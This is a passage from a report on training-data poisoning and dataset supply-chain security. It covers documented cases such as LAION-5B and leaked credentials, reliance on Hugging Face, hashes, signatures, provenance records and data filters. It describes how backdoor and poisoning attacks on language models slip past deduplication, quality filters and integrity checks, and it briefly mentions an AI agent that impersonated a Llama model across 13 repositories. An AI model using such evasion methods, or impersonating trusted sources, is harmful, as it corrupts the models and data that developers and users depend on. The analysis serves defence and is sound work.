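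If the answers were accurate, about 780 of these organisations suffered data poisoning in a single year. That is hard to believe because so few cases have been documented anywhere. An organisation would know its data had been poisoned only if it trained or fine-tuned a model, found altered examples in the data and ruled out ordinary errors. The guidance itself warns that poisoning is hard to detect. Some respondents may have meant that somebody fed bad information to a chatbot, or that a model gave strange answers.

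Another survey shows how uncertain such answers can be. ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* reports that 35% of organisations could not say whether they had suffered an attack that used AI, such as machine-written phishing emails. Those attacks should be easier to notice than a few altered rows in a training set. The ISMS.online survey is reasonable evidence that security staff worry about poisoning, but poor evidence of how often it happens.

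### Cases that outsiders can examine

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, separates real incidents from exercises by researchers. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the catalogue, lists the 2020 poisoning of VirusTotal among the related incidents. VirusTotal collects suspicious files and shares them with security companies, which can use them to train software that recognises malware. The case shows that people outside the laboratory have tampered with a shared collection, but it involved malware samples and is weak evidence about the text datasets behind chatbots. PromptRiskDB's *Web-Scale Data Poisoning* lists the expired-domain attack as an exercise.

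The Pravda network is more relevant to language models. Common Crawl, a source of training data, is confirmed to contain the network's propaganda articles. This does not confirm an attack on a model, and the network's operators may have been writing for search engines or human readers.

The lack of a proven case is not strong evidence that none has occurred, because few companies disclose their training data and a model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. Bad behaviour would not prove that an attacker was responsible either. Li, Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can also weaken a model's safety training, so a company whose chatbot stopped refusing dangerous requests might blame poisoned data when its own ordinary data had caused the problem.

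## Flawed datasets that stay in use, and reliance on one host

A dataset can be harmful even if no one has attacked it. Curators have learned after publication that their datasets contained illegal images, pirated books or photographs of people who had not agreed to take part. By then, many other people had copies. The curators could take down their own page but had little control over anything else. A curator who discovered poisoned examples in a popular dataset would face the same problem, so these cases give some idea of how well a repair would work.

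### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a dataset made up of links, included some that led to child sexual abuse material. Developers had used parts of the dataset to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

The researchers couldn't look through the dataset for such images, because possessing them is a crime. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how they instead used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that computes a perceptual hash of an image and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. They also compared cryptographic hashes, ran image classifiers and searched for images that resembled earlier matches. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team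 viewed none of the abuse images. It reported its matches to child protection organisations in the US and Canada, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

404 Media reported that the team found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the team examined more than 32 million of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries and thought 1,008 was probably "a significant undercount". Scaling up from that sample would not give a valid estimate of the total, because the team had concentrated on entries that were likely to match.

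LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, had filtered it for such material before publication, but the filters missed these images. LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December, the day before Stanford published its report. It later complained that it had first heard of the findings from the news agency Bloomberg, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. This is a fair criticism, because security researchers normally warn the responsible organisation first. However, 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders had earlier discussed whether their datasets might contain abuse images.

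In its first statement, LAION (2023) stressed that it had published only links, not images. The illegal files were therefore on the computers of people who had used the links. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset certainly had abuse images unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to avoid them.

### The cleaned version and the old copies

LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. To find the illegal links, it obtained more than 16 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and another 3,114 from Thiel. LAION already had hashes of the images in its own dataset, so it could find the abuse images without opening any links. It had computed these hashes in early 2023 as a defence against poisoning, in response to Carlini and colleagues' research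 on expired domains.

The Canadian centre's list produced 1,129 matches, the charity's 18 and Thiel's 1,714. The total exceeds the 2,236 links that LAION removed, so the lists presumably overlapped. LAION (2024) calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead. LAION goes too far in saying that the figure also refutes claims that the dataset had many thousands of such links, since exact hashes miss resized copies and images that nobody has reported.

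Publishing the corrected list created another danger. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links, anyone with the old list could have compared the two and obtained a directory of abuse images. LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries, most of them legal, so the comparison no longer singles out the illegal ones. People with old copies can clean them by deleting everything that is missing from the new list. LAION urged them to do so but cannot know how many did.

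The models were harder to withdraw. Stanford's report recommended that developers retire image generators trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face about eight months later, but other users have since re-uploaded copies there.

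Nobody has measured how the illegal images affected these models. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford group thought the images probably made the models better at producing harmful images, and was especially concerned about victims who appeared in the dataset repeatedly. The 1,008 validated links made up only 0.000017% of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with 1,000 altered images per target, but all the images for each target reinforced the same false association. Stable Diffusion was trained on only parts of LAION-5B, so it is unclear how many of the illegal images were in its training data.

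The public record of which models used LAION's original dataset is now misleading. The Hugging Face page for the cleaned version lists several IDEFICS models, which can answer questions about images, as having trained on it. But their developers last updated them in October 2023, ten months before the cleaned version came out. The models are probably listed because LAION reused the original dataset's page and Hugging Face carried over the list of models.

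### Working passwords in Common Crawl

Common Crawl's December 2024 crawl contained passwords and other credentials that website developers had accidentally left in their pages. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that the security company Truffle Security scanned 400 terabytes from the crawl, covering 2.67 billion pages, and tested each suspected credential by trying to log in to the service it belonged to. The company found 11,908 that worked, spread over 2.76 million pages. One appeared 57,029 times, across 1,871 subdomains.

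Truffle Security's title overstates its finding, because the company scanned Common Crawl and not DeepSeek's own training data. Many of the credentials were in web forms and JavaScript, which curators usually discard when they extract a page's main text. Probably far fewer reached any model, but nobody outside the companies that trained the models can check.

Truffle Security made many of these credentials harmless without changing any copy of the crawl. It contacted the companies whose customers had leaked the most credentials, instead of some 12,000 website owners, many of whom would not have understood the warning. Together they cancelled or replaced several thousand credentials. Cancelling a password makes it useless to everyone who has a copy, but this remedy does not work for abuse images or pirated books, which stay illegal wherever they are.

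Cancelling credentials doesn't solve the problem that prompted the search: language models often advise programmers to write passwords directly into their code. Leon suspects that models learn to do this from examples on the web, and a cancelled password is as bad an example as a working one. He acknowledges that other training data and later fine-tuning also affect what models recommend, so the search doesn't prove that Common Crawl causes the bad advice.

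### Books and faces

Books3 was a collection of roughly 196,000 books, many of them pirated, that the programmer Shawn Presser released in 2020. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, included it in The Pile, the public text collection that Alber and colleagues later used to simulate medical data poisoning. In August 2023 the website that hosted Books3 removed it after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. Hugging Face also disabled its page for the collection.

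By then, Meta had trained the first Llama model on Books3, as its researchers disclosed in their paper. People who had downloaded The Pile still had the books, and copies continued to circulate on file-sharing networks. Others published versions of The Pile without Books3. Two developers who say they trained on The Pile may therefore have used different data.

The most systematic evidence comes from *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), in which Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets for recognising faces or people. Curators had withdrawn two of the datasets in 2019 after criticism over privacy: Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, which contained about ten million photographs collected from the web, and DukeMTMC, made from surveillance video of students at Duke University.

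Both datasets remained easy to get, and researchers kept publishing papers that used them. Often they used a derivative, such as a version of MS-Celeb-1M with mislabelled faces removed. These versions had their own names and download pages, so a researcher could use one without learning that the original had been withdrawn. Some users probably knew about the withdrawal but continued so they could compare their results with earlier ones. The study covered only published papers, so it couldn't show how companies used the data privately.

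### Why a curator can't recall a dataset

Curators who find a flaw in a dataset can rarely contact the people who downloaded it. Most public datasets on Hugging Face don't require an account to download, so a curator may know that a dataset has been downloaded 400,000 times but not who downloaded it. The curator can add a warning to the dataset's page, but developers who already have the files have little reason to visit it again.

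A curator can keep better records by asking people to identify themselves before downloading. LAION requires users to give their affiliation and accept certain conditions before they download Re-LAION-5B, so it could email them if it found another fault. But the email would reach only people who had downloaded the dataset from that page, not anyone they had given a copy to.

Derived datasets make the problem worse. If the curators of RedPajama removed a harmful document, copies could remain in Dolma and in the OLMo 2 mixture. The curators of each later dataset would have to hear about the fault, find the document in their own version and publish a correction. The document may be harder to find if a filter has changed its text or identifying number.

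Requesting a fixed revision of a dataset, a common safety measure, protects developers from an attacker's changes but also keeps them from receiving the curator's corrections. The safest approach is to request a fixed revision and check regularly for corrections, but many projects won't keep doing that work after training ends.

The cost of retraining discourages even developers who know about a fault. In 2022, Stability AI's founder put the computing cost of the original Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, and the largest language models cost far more. A developer must weigh that expense against a fault whose effect on the model is uncertain and perhaps too small to measure. Many will correct the data for their next model and leave the current one in use. Retraining also doesn't remove copies of a public model that other people have already downloaded.

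This matters even more for deliberate poisoning than for accidents. An attacker whose poisoned dataset stayed up for a week could benefit for years from models trained that week and from derivatives of the dataset.

### What depends on Hugging Face

Many developers get their datasets from Hugging Face, so a fault or a decision at that company can affect thousands of projects at once. A training script that requests a dataset by name will fail if the site is down, unless the loader saved a copy during an earlier run. For most projects, a short outage only causes a delay, but a developer who rents hundreds of processors by the hour could lose a lot of money.

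A government can also cut off access. In October 2023, Hugging Face confirmed to the news site Semafor that China had blocked its site. Developers in China turned to volunteers who relay the site's files from another address, and to ModelScope, a similar repository run by the Chinese company Alibaba.

Hugging Face's own decisions can have the same effect as an outage. When it dropped support for dataset scripts, for example, the GAIA benchmark stopped loading in the new version of Hugging Face's library. The company could also limit free downloads or require an account for every dataset. If it removes a dataset, as it did with Books3, code that loads it by name stops working. The removal may be justified, but a developer who didn't keep a copy can no longer repeat an earlier experiment or examine what a model was trained on.

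Alternatives to Hugging Face exist, though none has the same range. Google's Kaggle hosts many datasets for competitions and teaching. CERN, the European physics laboratory, runs Zenodo, an archive for research data meant to last for decades. Academic Torrents distributes large datasets directly between users' computers, so the files don't depend on one company's servers. Common Crawl's official archive is also independent of Hugging Face.

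Developers can also keep their own copies. This costs almost nothing for a small collection such as GSM8K. At a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing the original 44-terabyte release of FineWeb would cost about $900 a month, which a company could afford but many students and volunteers could not.

Using a mirror means trusting the people who run it, since they can alter files as easily as someone who has stolen the curator's access key. Mirrors keep a dataset available when its host fails, but they also keep a harmful dataset available after its curator has removed it.

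### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Dependence on Hugging Face became a more prominent issue on 3 September 2026, when Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who stay. The announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), lists 18 million users, three million models and 500,000 datasets on the site. Hugging Face's own listing from June showed more than twice as many datasets.

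Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to everyone and that users would not need Nvidia chips. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that Nvidia made similar commitments in a filing with the US financial regulator. Users would still be able to upload and download the datasets of their choice, "consistent with Hugging Face's existing practices", and the site would continue to support other companies' chips.

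These commitments address the main commercial worry, which Fortune (2026) describes as a debate over whether Nvidia would subtly steer developers towards its own hardware. They have less to do with data security. Huang wrote that Nvidia's engineers could help improve the site's reliability and safety, but he announced no standard for screening datasets or telling users about harmful ones.

The purchase would also give Nvidia information that other companies don't have. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that Nvidia could see which datasets customers download. Nvidia trains its own models and has published more than 250 datasets on the site, so it would be competing with other users of a repository it runs. There is no evidence that it plans to misuse this position. But companies that don't want a competitor to know what they are training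 on would have a new reason to download elsewhere.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, reports that he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. In the summer of 2026, he approached Nvidia about a sale because Hugging Face needed more resources and greater scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. He also blamed the July 2026 breach on engineering mistakes, which a richer owner might help prevent.

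Regulators could still stop the sale. In an October Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, two unnamed people said that the US Justice Department had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Such questions are routine in large mergers and don't necessarily lead to a lawsuit, but Nvidia's $40 billion bid for the chip designer Arm collapsed in 2022 after competition authorities objected (The Next Web, 2026).

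Huang's resignation on 12 November raised doubts about the purchase because he had championed open models, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. He returned on 1 December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the sale still needed regulators' approval and that the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. Hugging Face remains independent until the sale is complete.

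### Whether one large host makes datasets safer

A central host can protect people who would never check a dataset themselves. Hugging Face runs antivirus software and other scanners on uploaded files, which a small university group could not easily do for everything it downloads. When the site removes a malicious page, nobody else can download from it. If the AI agent that imitated a Llama model had put its 13 repositories on unrelated websites, someone would have had to persuade each site's owner to remove them.

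The LAION case supports this argument. Stanford Internet Observatory said that open datasets are so hard to clean or withdraw partly because no central authority hosts the data. LAION controlled its list, but the images were on other people's websites and on the computers of everyone who had downloaded them. Truffle Security also made progress by finding a few companies that could each cancel many passwords.

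A flaw in a central host exposes everyone who uses it. The July 2026 intruder's access to Hugging Face's source code, for example, could have endangered far more people than an attack on one curator. Central scanning has a similar weakness, because an attacker who learns to evade the scanner on one popular site can reach most developers.

The advantages of relying on one host are greatest for hostile code and known illegal images, which a scanner can recognise and the host can delete. They are much smaller for poisoned text, because a host can't remove examples that nobody has identified. Developers can get most of the benefit without depending completely on Hugging Face if they download a dataset there, keep their own copy of the revision they used and watch the original page for warnings. They will still have the data if the site fails or removes it, but they will have to delete any harmful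 examples from their copy themselves.

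## Hashes, signatures and records of origin

A developer who downloads a dataset can use hashes to check that the files match the ones the curator published, and digital signatures to check who approved them. Provenance records describe where the curator got the contents and how they were later changed. Of the three, provenance records take the most work to produce and depend most on people telling the truth.

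### One fingerprint for a whole dataset

A large dataset can have thousands of files, each with its own hash to compare. A manifest reduces these to a single fingerprint. A program lists the path and hash of every file, then hashes the list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest for models, and the same method works for datasets. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened.

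| File | Hash when published | Hash after someone edits one answer in the second file |
|---|---|---|
| train-1.parquet | 3fa9… | 3fa9… |
| train-2.parquet | b07c… | 9d12… |
| README.md | 51de… | 51de… |
| **The list itself** | **e84b…** | **20f7…** |

The edit changes the second file's hash, which changes the list and therefore the fingerprint. Renaming, adding or deleting a file also changes the list. A developer only needs to compare the fingerprint on the bottom line. If it differs, the lines above show which file changed, but not which row.

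The expected fingerprint has to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. If the curator publishes it only on the dataset's page, an attacker who steals the curator's access key can replace both the data and the fingerprint. A developer could detect the change by comparing the new fingerprint with a copy of the original in a research paper, on the curator's own website or in the developer's records from an earlier download.

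A hash also changes when the data changes in ways that don't matter for training, such as when the same rows are saved in another format or order. Once a developer has filtered or converted the data, the curator's hash no longer matches, and the developer needs a new manifest. The NSA and its partners recommend signing a dataset on arrival, storing every lasting change as a new entry with a note of what changed, and checking the stored data before each training run. If the check fails, they advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database. These steps guard against dishonest staff and intruders on the developer's own network, who could alter the data long after it passed the curator's check.

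### Fixing a revision on Hugging Face

Hugging Face automatically gives every dataset a fingerprint of this kind. It keeps datasets in Git, a system for tracking changes to files, and uses pointers in place of large files, according to *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026). A pointer is a short text file that contains the large file's hash. Git hashes the small files and the pointers, then hashes the results together with the previous revision's code, the author's name and the date to produce the new revision's code.

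A developer has to request this code to benefit from it. According to Hugging Face's *Loading methods*, the loader takes the current files from the "main" branch unless the developer specifies a revision, which can be a code or a tag (a readable label such as "v1.0"). The account holder can move a tag to different files, so only the code is fixed. Developers should record the full code, because the seven-character version that the site displays has only about 268 million possible values, and an attacker's computer could generate revisions until one matched.

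According to Hugging Face's *Build and load*, the loader by default checks the number of splits (portions such as training and test data), the number of examples in each split, and the list of downloaded files. It can also check each file's hash, but doesn't by default.

The default checks can catch an incomplete download but are little use against deliberate tampering, because an attacker can rewrite answers without changing the number of examples, as the stranger did in the invented "northfield" case. The documentation says that if the numbers differ, the dataset's author has probably changed the files, and it suggests asking for the expected values to be updated. That explanation is usually right, but the advice encourages users to treat a possible sign of tampering as routine maintenance.

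With the hash check off, a developer who requests a fixed revision still relies on Hugging Face to send the right files. This is safer than relying on whoever currently controls the account, although the July 2026 breach showed that intruders can get into Hugging Face's systems too. To remove this dependence, the developer can hash the downloaded files and compare the results with a saved manifest.

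The storage buckets that Hugging Face's *Introducing Buckets* (2026) announced in March are unversioned, so data in them has no revision to pin. Developers may overlook this because the command for loading a dataset from a bucket is almost the same as for an ordinary dataset. Anyone who trains on data from a bucket needs to keep a copy and make a manifest of it.

### How curators can sign a dataset

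A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the files. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, one kept private and the other published. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the manifest, and anyone with the public key can check it. An attacker who alters a file can recompute the hashes but can't produce a valid new signature without the private key. The signature stays valid wherever the files are stored, so a developer can download them from a mirror without trusting its operators.

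The NSA and its partners recommend that the original version of a dataset be signed and that whoever makes a later change sign the new version. They also recommend keeping the dataset's history in a signed database that allows new entries but no changes to old ones, so that nobody can secretly rewrite it.

Hugging Face lets account holders sign revisions with GPG, a signing program. Its guide *Signing commits with GPG* explains that Git accepts any author name an uploader enters, so a stranger can publish a change as "Elon Musk". The site marks a revision as verified if its signature matches a public key in the author's account and as unverified if it can't confirm the signature. Signing is optional, and an unsigned revision has no mark.

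A thief with only an access key could upload new files but couldn't sign them as the curator. A thief who could log in to the website might be able to, because account holders add their public keys on a settings page, where the thief could presumably add one too.

Developers also have to look for the mark themselves. The loader's documented checks don't include signatures, so a script that requests the latest files may receive an unsigned revision without warning. Checking signatures outside the website has also been difficult. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, an undated thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user reported that Git on a local computer gave different results from the website because some signers' public keys couldn't be found. Staff replied that they had discussed publishing the keys but had no date for it. If those keys are still unavailable, developers depend on Hugging Face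 both to supply the files and to check the signatures.

### Signing tools built for models

Newer tools produce signatures that don't depend on one hosting site. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, who led the work, came from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The software makes a manifest, signs it and saves the result in a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged. Signers can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate or a service called Sigstore, according to OpenSSF's project page.

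With Sigstore, curators don't have to protect a private key for years. The curator logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key. The curator's software signs the manifest with that key, and Sigstore adds an entry to a public log. Someone who took over the curator's Google account could still sign manifests as the curator, but the curator could notice the entry in the log.

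To check a signature, the developer has to specify who should have made it. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the signer's expected identity and login provider as well as the files. The identity matters because an impostor can sign a poisoned dataset with their own account and produce a valid signature. The developer needs a reliable way to learn the curator's signing identity, perhaps from a paper or an official website. A developer who mistakes an imitation page for the real one may also copy the impostor's identity from it.

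The same tools can cover datasets. OpenSSF describes a format that can put a model's weights (its learned numbers), settings and datasets in one signed bundle. A talk listed by SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific computing, presented an extension that recorded the hashes of models, datasets and related files in one manifest.

Model signing appears to be further along than dataset signing. Nvidia says it signs each version of its models in the OpenSSF format, whereas Google (2025) described signing datasets as a future goal when version 1.0 came out. A curator could sign a dataset today, since a manifest can list any kind of file, but developers probably can't count on the datasets they download being signed.

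Signing a model and its dataset together would be useful after an incident because it would link the two. However, the signature would prove only that the developer had listed that dataset, not that the developer had trained the model on it or had used no other training data.

### Records of where the data came from

The most common provenance record on Hugging Face is the dataset card, a page the curator writes to describe the dataset. The community's template has five sections: description, structure, creation, considerations for use, and additional information. The creation section is the most useful for security because it covers where the data came from and who labelled it. Cards are mainly for human readers, but their header contains some labels that software can use.

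In 2024 MLCommons, a group of companies and universities, introduced Croissant, a format for describing a dataset's files, columns and licence so that search engines and loaders can read the same description. Hugging Face generates Croissant descriptions automatically for many datasets, which spreads the format without extra work for curators. The software can describe only what is in the repository. For example, it can list the columns in a table of conversations, but it can't detect that the curator copied half the conversations from another dataset.

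The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, designed its provenance standards for businesses that buy or exchange data. The standards cover the data's source, how and when it was produced, and what others may do with it. A paying customer can require this information in a contract, but a developer who downloads a volunteer's free dataset has much less influence over what the volunteer provides.

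Content credentials are signed records that a camera or editing program attaches to a photograph, recording or other media file to show its origin and later edits. The NSA and its partners recommend them for tracking training data, but accept that they can't show whether the content is true. For example, an attacker can attach accurate credentials to a misleading picture. Most older images have no credentials, and many websites remove them when they resize a picture, so a developer who rejected every image without credentials would lose most of a web dataset.

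An AI bill of materials lists the datasets, models and software in a system, with their versions and the relationships between them. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats for listing software components, now have versions for AI. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) explains that SPDX is adding ways to represent datasets, models and the links between them, while CycloneDX treats a model as a component with its own origin and licence. NCSC-NZ's multi-agency guidance of March 2026, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, advises organisations to require and maintain such lists, and to choose models whose lists include their training data sources.

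People keep merging datasets into larger ones, which makes any of these records hard to maintain. A card that describes one dataset well is difficult to combine with 200 others. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose using software to generate a structured record that works like a bibliography. Someone who merges two collections can then merge the records too.

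### Finding the models that used a withdrawn source

Suppose a company builds a fine-tuning dataset called "support-mix" from two public collections of customer conversations and keeps this short record:

| Item | Made from | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| support-mix, version 1 | riverbank/billing-chats, revision 4f2a…, 12,000 rows; oakhill/returns-chats, revision 91bd…, 8,000 rows | Removed 600 duplicates |
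| support-mix, version 2 | oakhill/returns-chats, revision 91bd…, 8,000 rows | None |
| Web assistant | A public model and support-mix, version 1 | Fine-tuned in March |
| Phone assistant | The same public model and support-mix, version 2 | Fine-tuned in May |
| Email assistant | Web assistant and 3,000 of the company's own emails | Fine-tuned in June |

In July the curator of "riverbank/billing-chats" finds poisoned rows and withdraws the dataset. The company searches the "made from" column for that name and finds version 1 of support-mix. It then searches for everything made from version 1, and repeats this until nothing new appears:

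*riverbank/billing-chats → support-mix, version 1 → web assistant → email assistant*

The phone assistant did not use the withdrawn source. The email assistant would have been the easiest to miss because the company never fine-tuned it on support-mix directly. It may have inherited the problem from the web assistant, and a record listing only each model's datasets would not have shown this.

The revision codes may narrow the search further. If the curator knows that the poisoned rows first appeared after revision 4f2a…, the company can rule out both assistants. If the curator doesn't know when the rows appeared, the company should treat both as affected.

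The answer is only as reliable as the upstream records. If the curator of "oakhill/returns-chats" had copied 500 conversations from "riverbank/billing-chats" without recording it, the phone assistant would wrongly appear safe. The record also can't be used to tell whether the poisoned rows changed a model's behaviour, so the company would still have to test or retrain the two affected assistants.

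### How accurate licence labels are

Most large tests of provenance records check licences, which state what other people may do with a dataset. A wrong licence creates legal problems, not a security flaw. But a curator can state a licence in one line, so frequent mistakes in licences are a reason to doubt details that take more effort to record.

Mahari and colleagues audited 1,858 datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections. For each dataset, they looked for a licence that its creators had given specifically to the data, and compared it with the licence shown on Hugging Face, GitHub and Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to their data and software.

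| Site | No licence stated | Same category as the audit | Too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

After the researchers searched the authors' papers and pages, only 31% of datasets were still without a licence. Much of the information missing from the hosting sites therefore existed elsewhere.

The abstract reports error rates above 50%, and the paper reports that 66% of the licences it analysed on Hugging Face were in the wrong category. Many of these errors are omissions, which makes the figures easy to misread. In the detailed counts, 48% of the datasets had no licence on Hugging Face although the researchers found one, and another 17% had a label that disagreed with the audit. The "too permissive" column also includes unlabelled datasets for which the researchers found a restrictive licence.

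Hugging Face's licence labels were unreliable even where they existed. The site listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use, but the researchers agreed on only 176. They found restrictions on commercial use for 122 and no data licence for the other 164. Usually, someone had mistaken the licence for a project's code for its data licence. Some of the disagreement also depends on interpretation, since the researchers counted OpenAI's terms of use as a ban on commercial use, and it is disputed whether that ban applies to people who did not generate the data themselves.

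More recent audits suggest that licence records are still poor. Jewitt and colleagues examined 1,015 datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences, which let people reuse material if they keep the licence text and copyright notice with it. They found that 96.5% of the datasets lacked the full licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a notice, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub.

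Information about origins also gets lost as other people reuse the data. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. The popular text-analysis model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has a permissive licence, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three require derivatives to keep the same terms. An application developer who checked only the model's label would not learn this.

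The study counted a popular dataset once for every chain that included it, so 62.3% is not the share of datasets without a licence. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the links from unlicensed datasets to licensed models. Better records for a small number of widely used datasets would therefore help many developers.

A dataset can also carry the wrong licence. Books3, a collection of largely pirated books, circulated under the permissive MIT licence although the copyright holders had granted no such rights. Software that checked only for a recognised licence would have accepted it.

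### How complete the records are

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets that Hugging Face had in March 2023. Only 58% had a dataset card, and nearly half of the cards were empty. The 7,433 datasets (31%) with any text on their cards received 95% of downloads. Among datasets with a card, 86 of the 100 most downloaded had text in all five sections of the template, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

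These results are based on a lenient measure of quality. The researchers used a program that counted a section as complete if it had a heading and any text below it, even one vague sentence. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) used a stricter method, in which people read 321 cards and judged their contents. Two thirds of the cards had at least some information about the dataset's structure, but only 18% documented where the data came from.

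The two studies used different samples, and both date from when Hugging Face had a small fraction of the million datasets it had reached by May 2026, so the percentages may have changed. Still, both suggest that a developer is unlikely to be able to trace a suspicious row in an obscure dataset.

Records that connect datasets to models are even rarer. Jewitt and colleagues collected data on 1.92 million Hugging Face models in August 2025 and found that developers had named the training datasets for 7.1% of them in the field the site provides. Other developers may name them in a paper or in the model's description, where software can't easily find them.

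Even a completed field may not identify a dataset. The researchers found 12,514 different dataset names in a smaller group of models that users had liked, plus the models they were built from. They matched 10,193 of these names to datasets on Hugging Face, which left nearly a fifth unidentified. Some names were ambiguous, for example, because developers had left out the account name and several accounts can have a dataset with the same name. If a curator withdrew a poisoned dataset, a search of this field would probably miss most of the affected models.

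### Which attacks these checks would have stopped

In its guidance, NCSC-NZ concedes the main weakness of hashes and signatures: a check "only verifies integrity against the source" and doesn't cover changes made before publication.

The following table applies this to the attacks described so far. It assumes that developers pin the dataset's revision before the attack, get the expected hash from a source other than the dataset's page, and know who should have signed the data.

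| Attack | Fixed revision | Hash | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with the curator's access key replaces the files | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if the thief lacks the signing key |
| Stranger registers the curator's old account name | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Impostor publishes a copy under a similar name | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| Buyer of an expired domain replaces an image | No effect | Stops it if the curator hashed each image | Stops it if the signature covers those hashes |
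| Vandal edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Website owner puts poisoned text in a page before a crawl | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Curator publishes poisoned examples under their own name | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Uploader exploits a flaw in the loader | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Pinning a dataset to one revision does not protect against an imitation page, because the developer pins the wrong dataset. It also does not protect against an expired domain, because the revision covers the list of addresses but not the images that the websites return. Pinning is still well worth doing because it takes one setting in the training script and stops the two attacks that could silently replace a dataset the developer already uses.

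Signatures would not have prevented the July 2026 breach either, because Hugging Face received exactly the files the intruder uploaded. A company could protect its own machines by loading only datasets signed by curators it knows. Hugging Face can't adopt this rule for its preview service without excluding most of the service's users.

Provenance records can help a developer avoid a doubtful source or find the affected models after an attack, but they don't block attacks automatically. NCSC-NZ predicts that tracking every change to a dataset since its creation will also make it possible to identify poisoned data early. This could work if the poison arrived as an unusual edit and somebody reviewed the edits, but not if the poison was there from the start. Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, with its time and author, yet Carlini and colleagues estimate that some well-timed malicious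 edits would reach a snapshot before an editor reversed them.

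## Screening the data and testing the model

A dataset can have a valid hash and signature and still contain poisoned examples, because the curator may have published them knowingly or without noticing. A developer can screen the examples before training or test the model afterwards, and official guidance recommends testing outside data before use. One training method guarantees that a few bad examples can't change an answer, but it requires far too much computation for a large language model.

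### What filters look for

Most curators already remove duplicates, which gets rid of an attacker's text if the same page appears on many websites. An attacker can avoid this by varying the wording. For their backdoor experiment, Hu and colleagues had a language model write documents covering 20 technical fields, with 500 topics in each field and 50 styles of document, such as a changelog or a forum answer. This gave 500,000 combinations, all of which could train a model to link the trigger to the command.

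Deduplication is also weak against comments planted on other people's websites, because the pages around the comments differ. When Graf and colleagues added a deduplication step to their simulated filters, just as many planted comments survived.

Quality filters look for signs of bad writing. In the same simulation, 28.8% of the pages with planted comments passed a set of rules on matters such as length, symbols and repetition. Of these, 40.4% passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a classifier that scores quality:

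*0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 5.5%*

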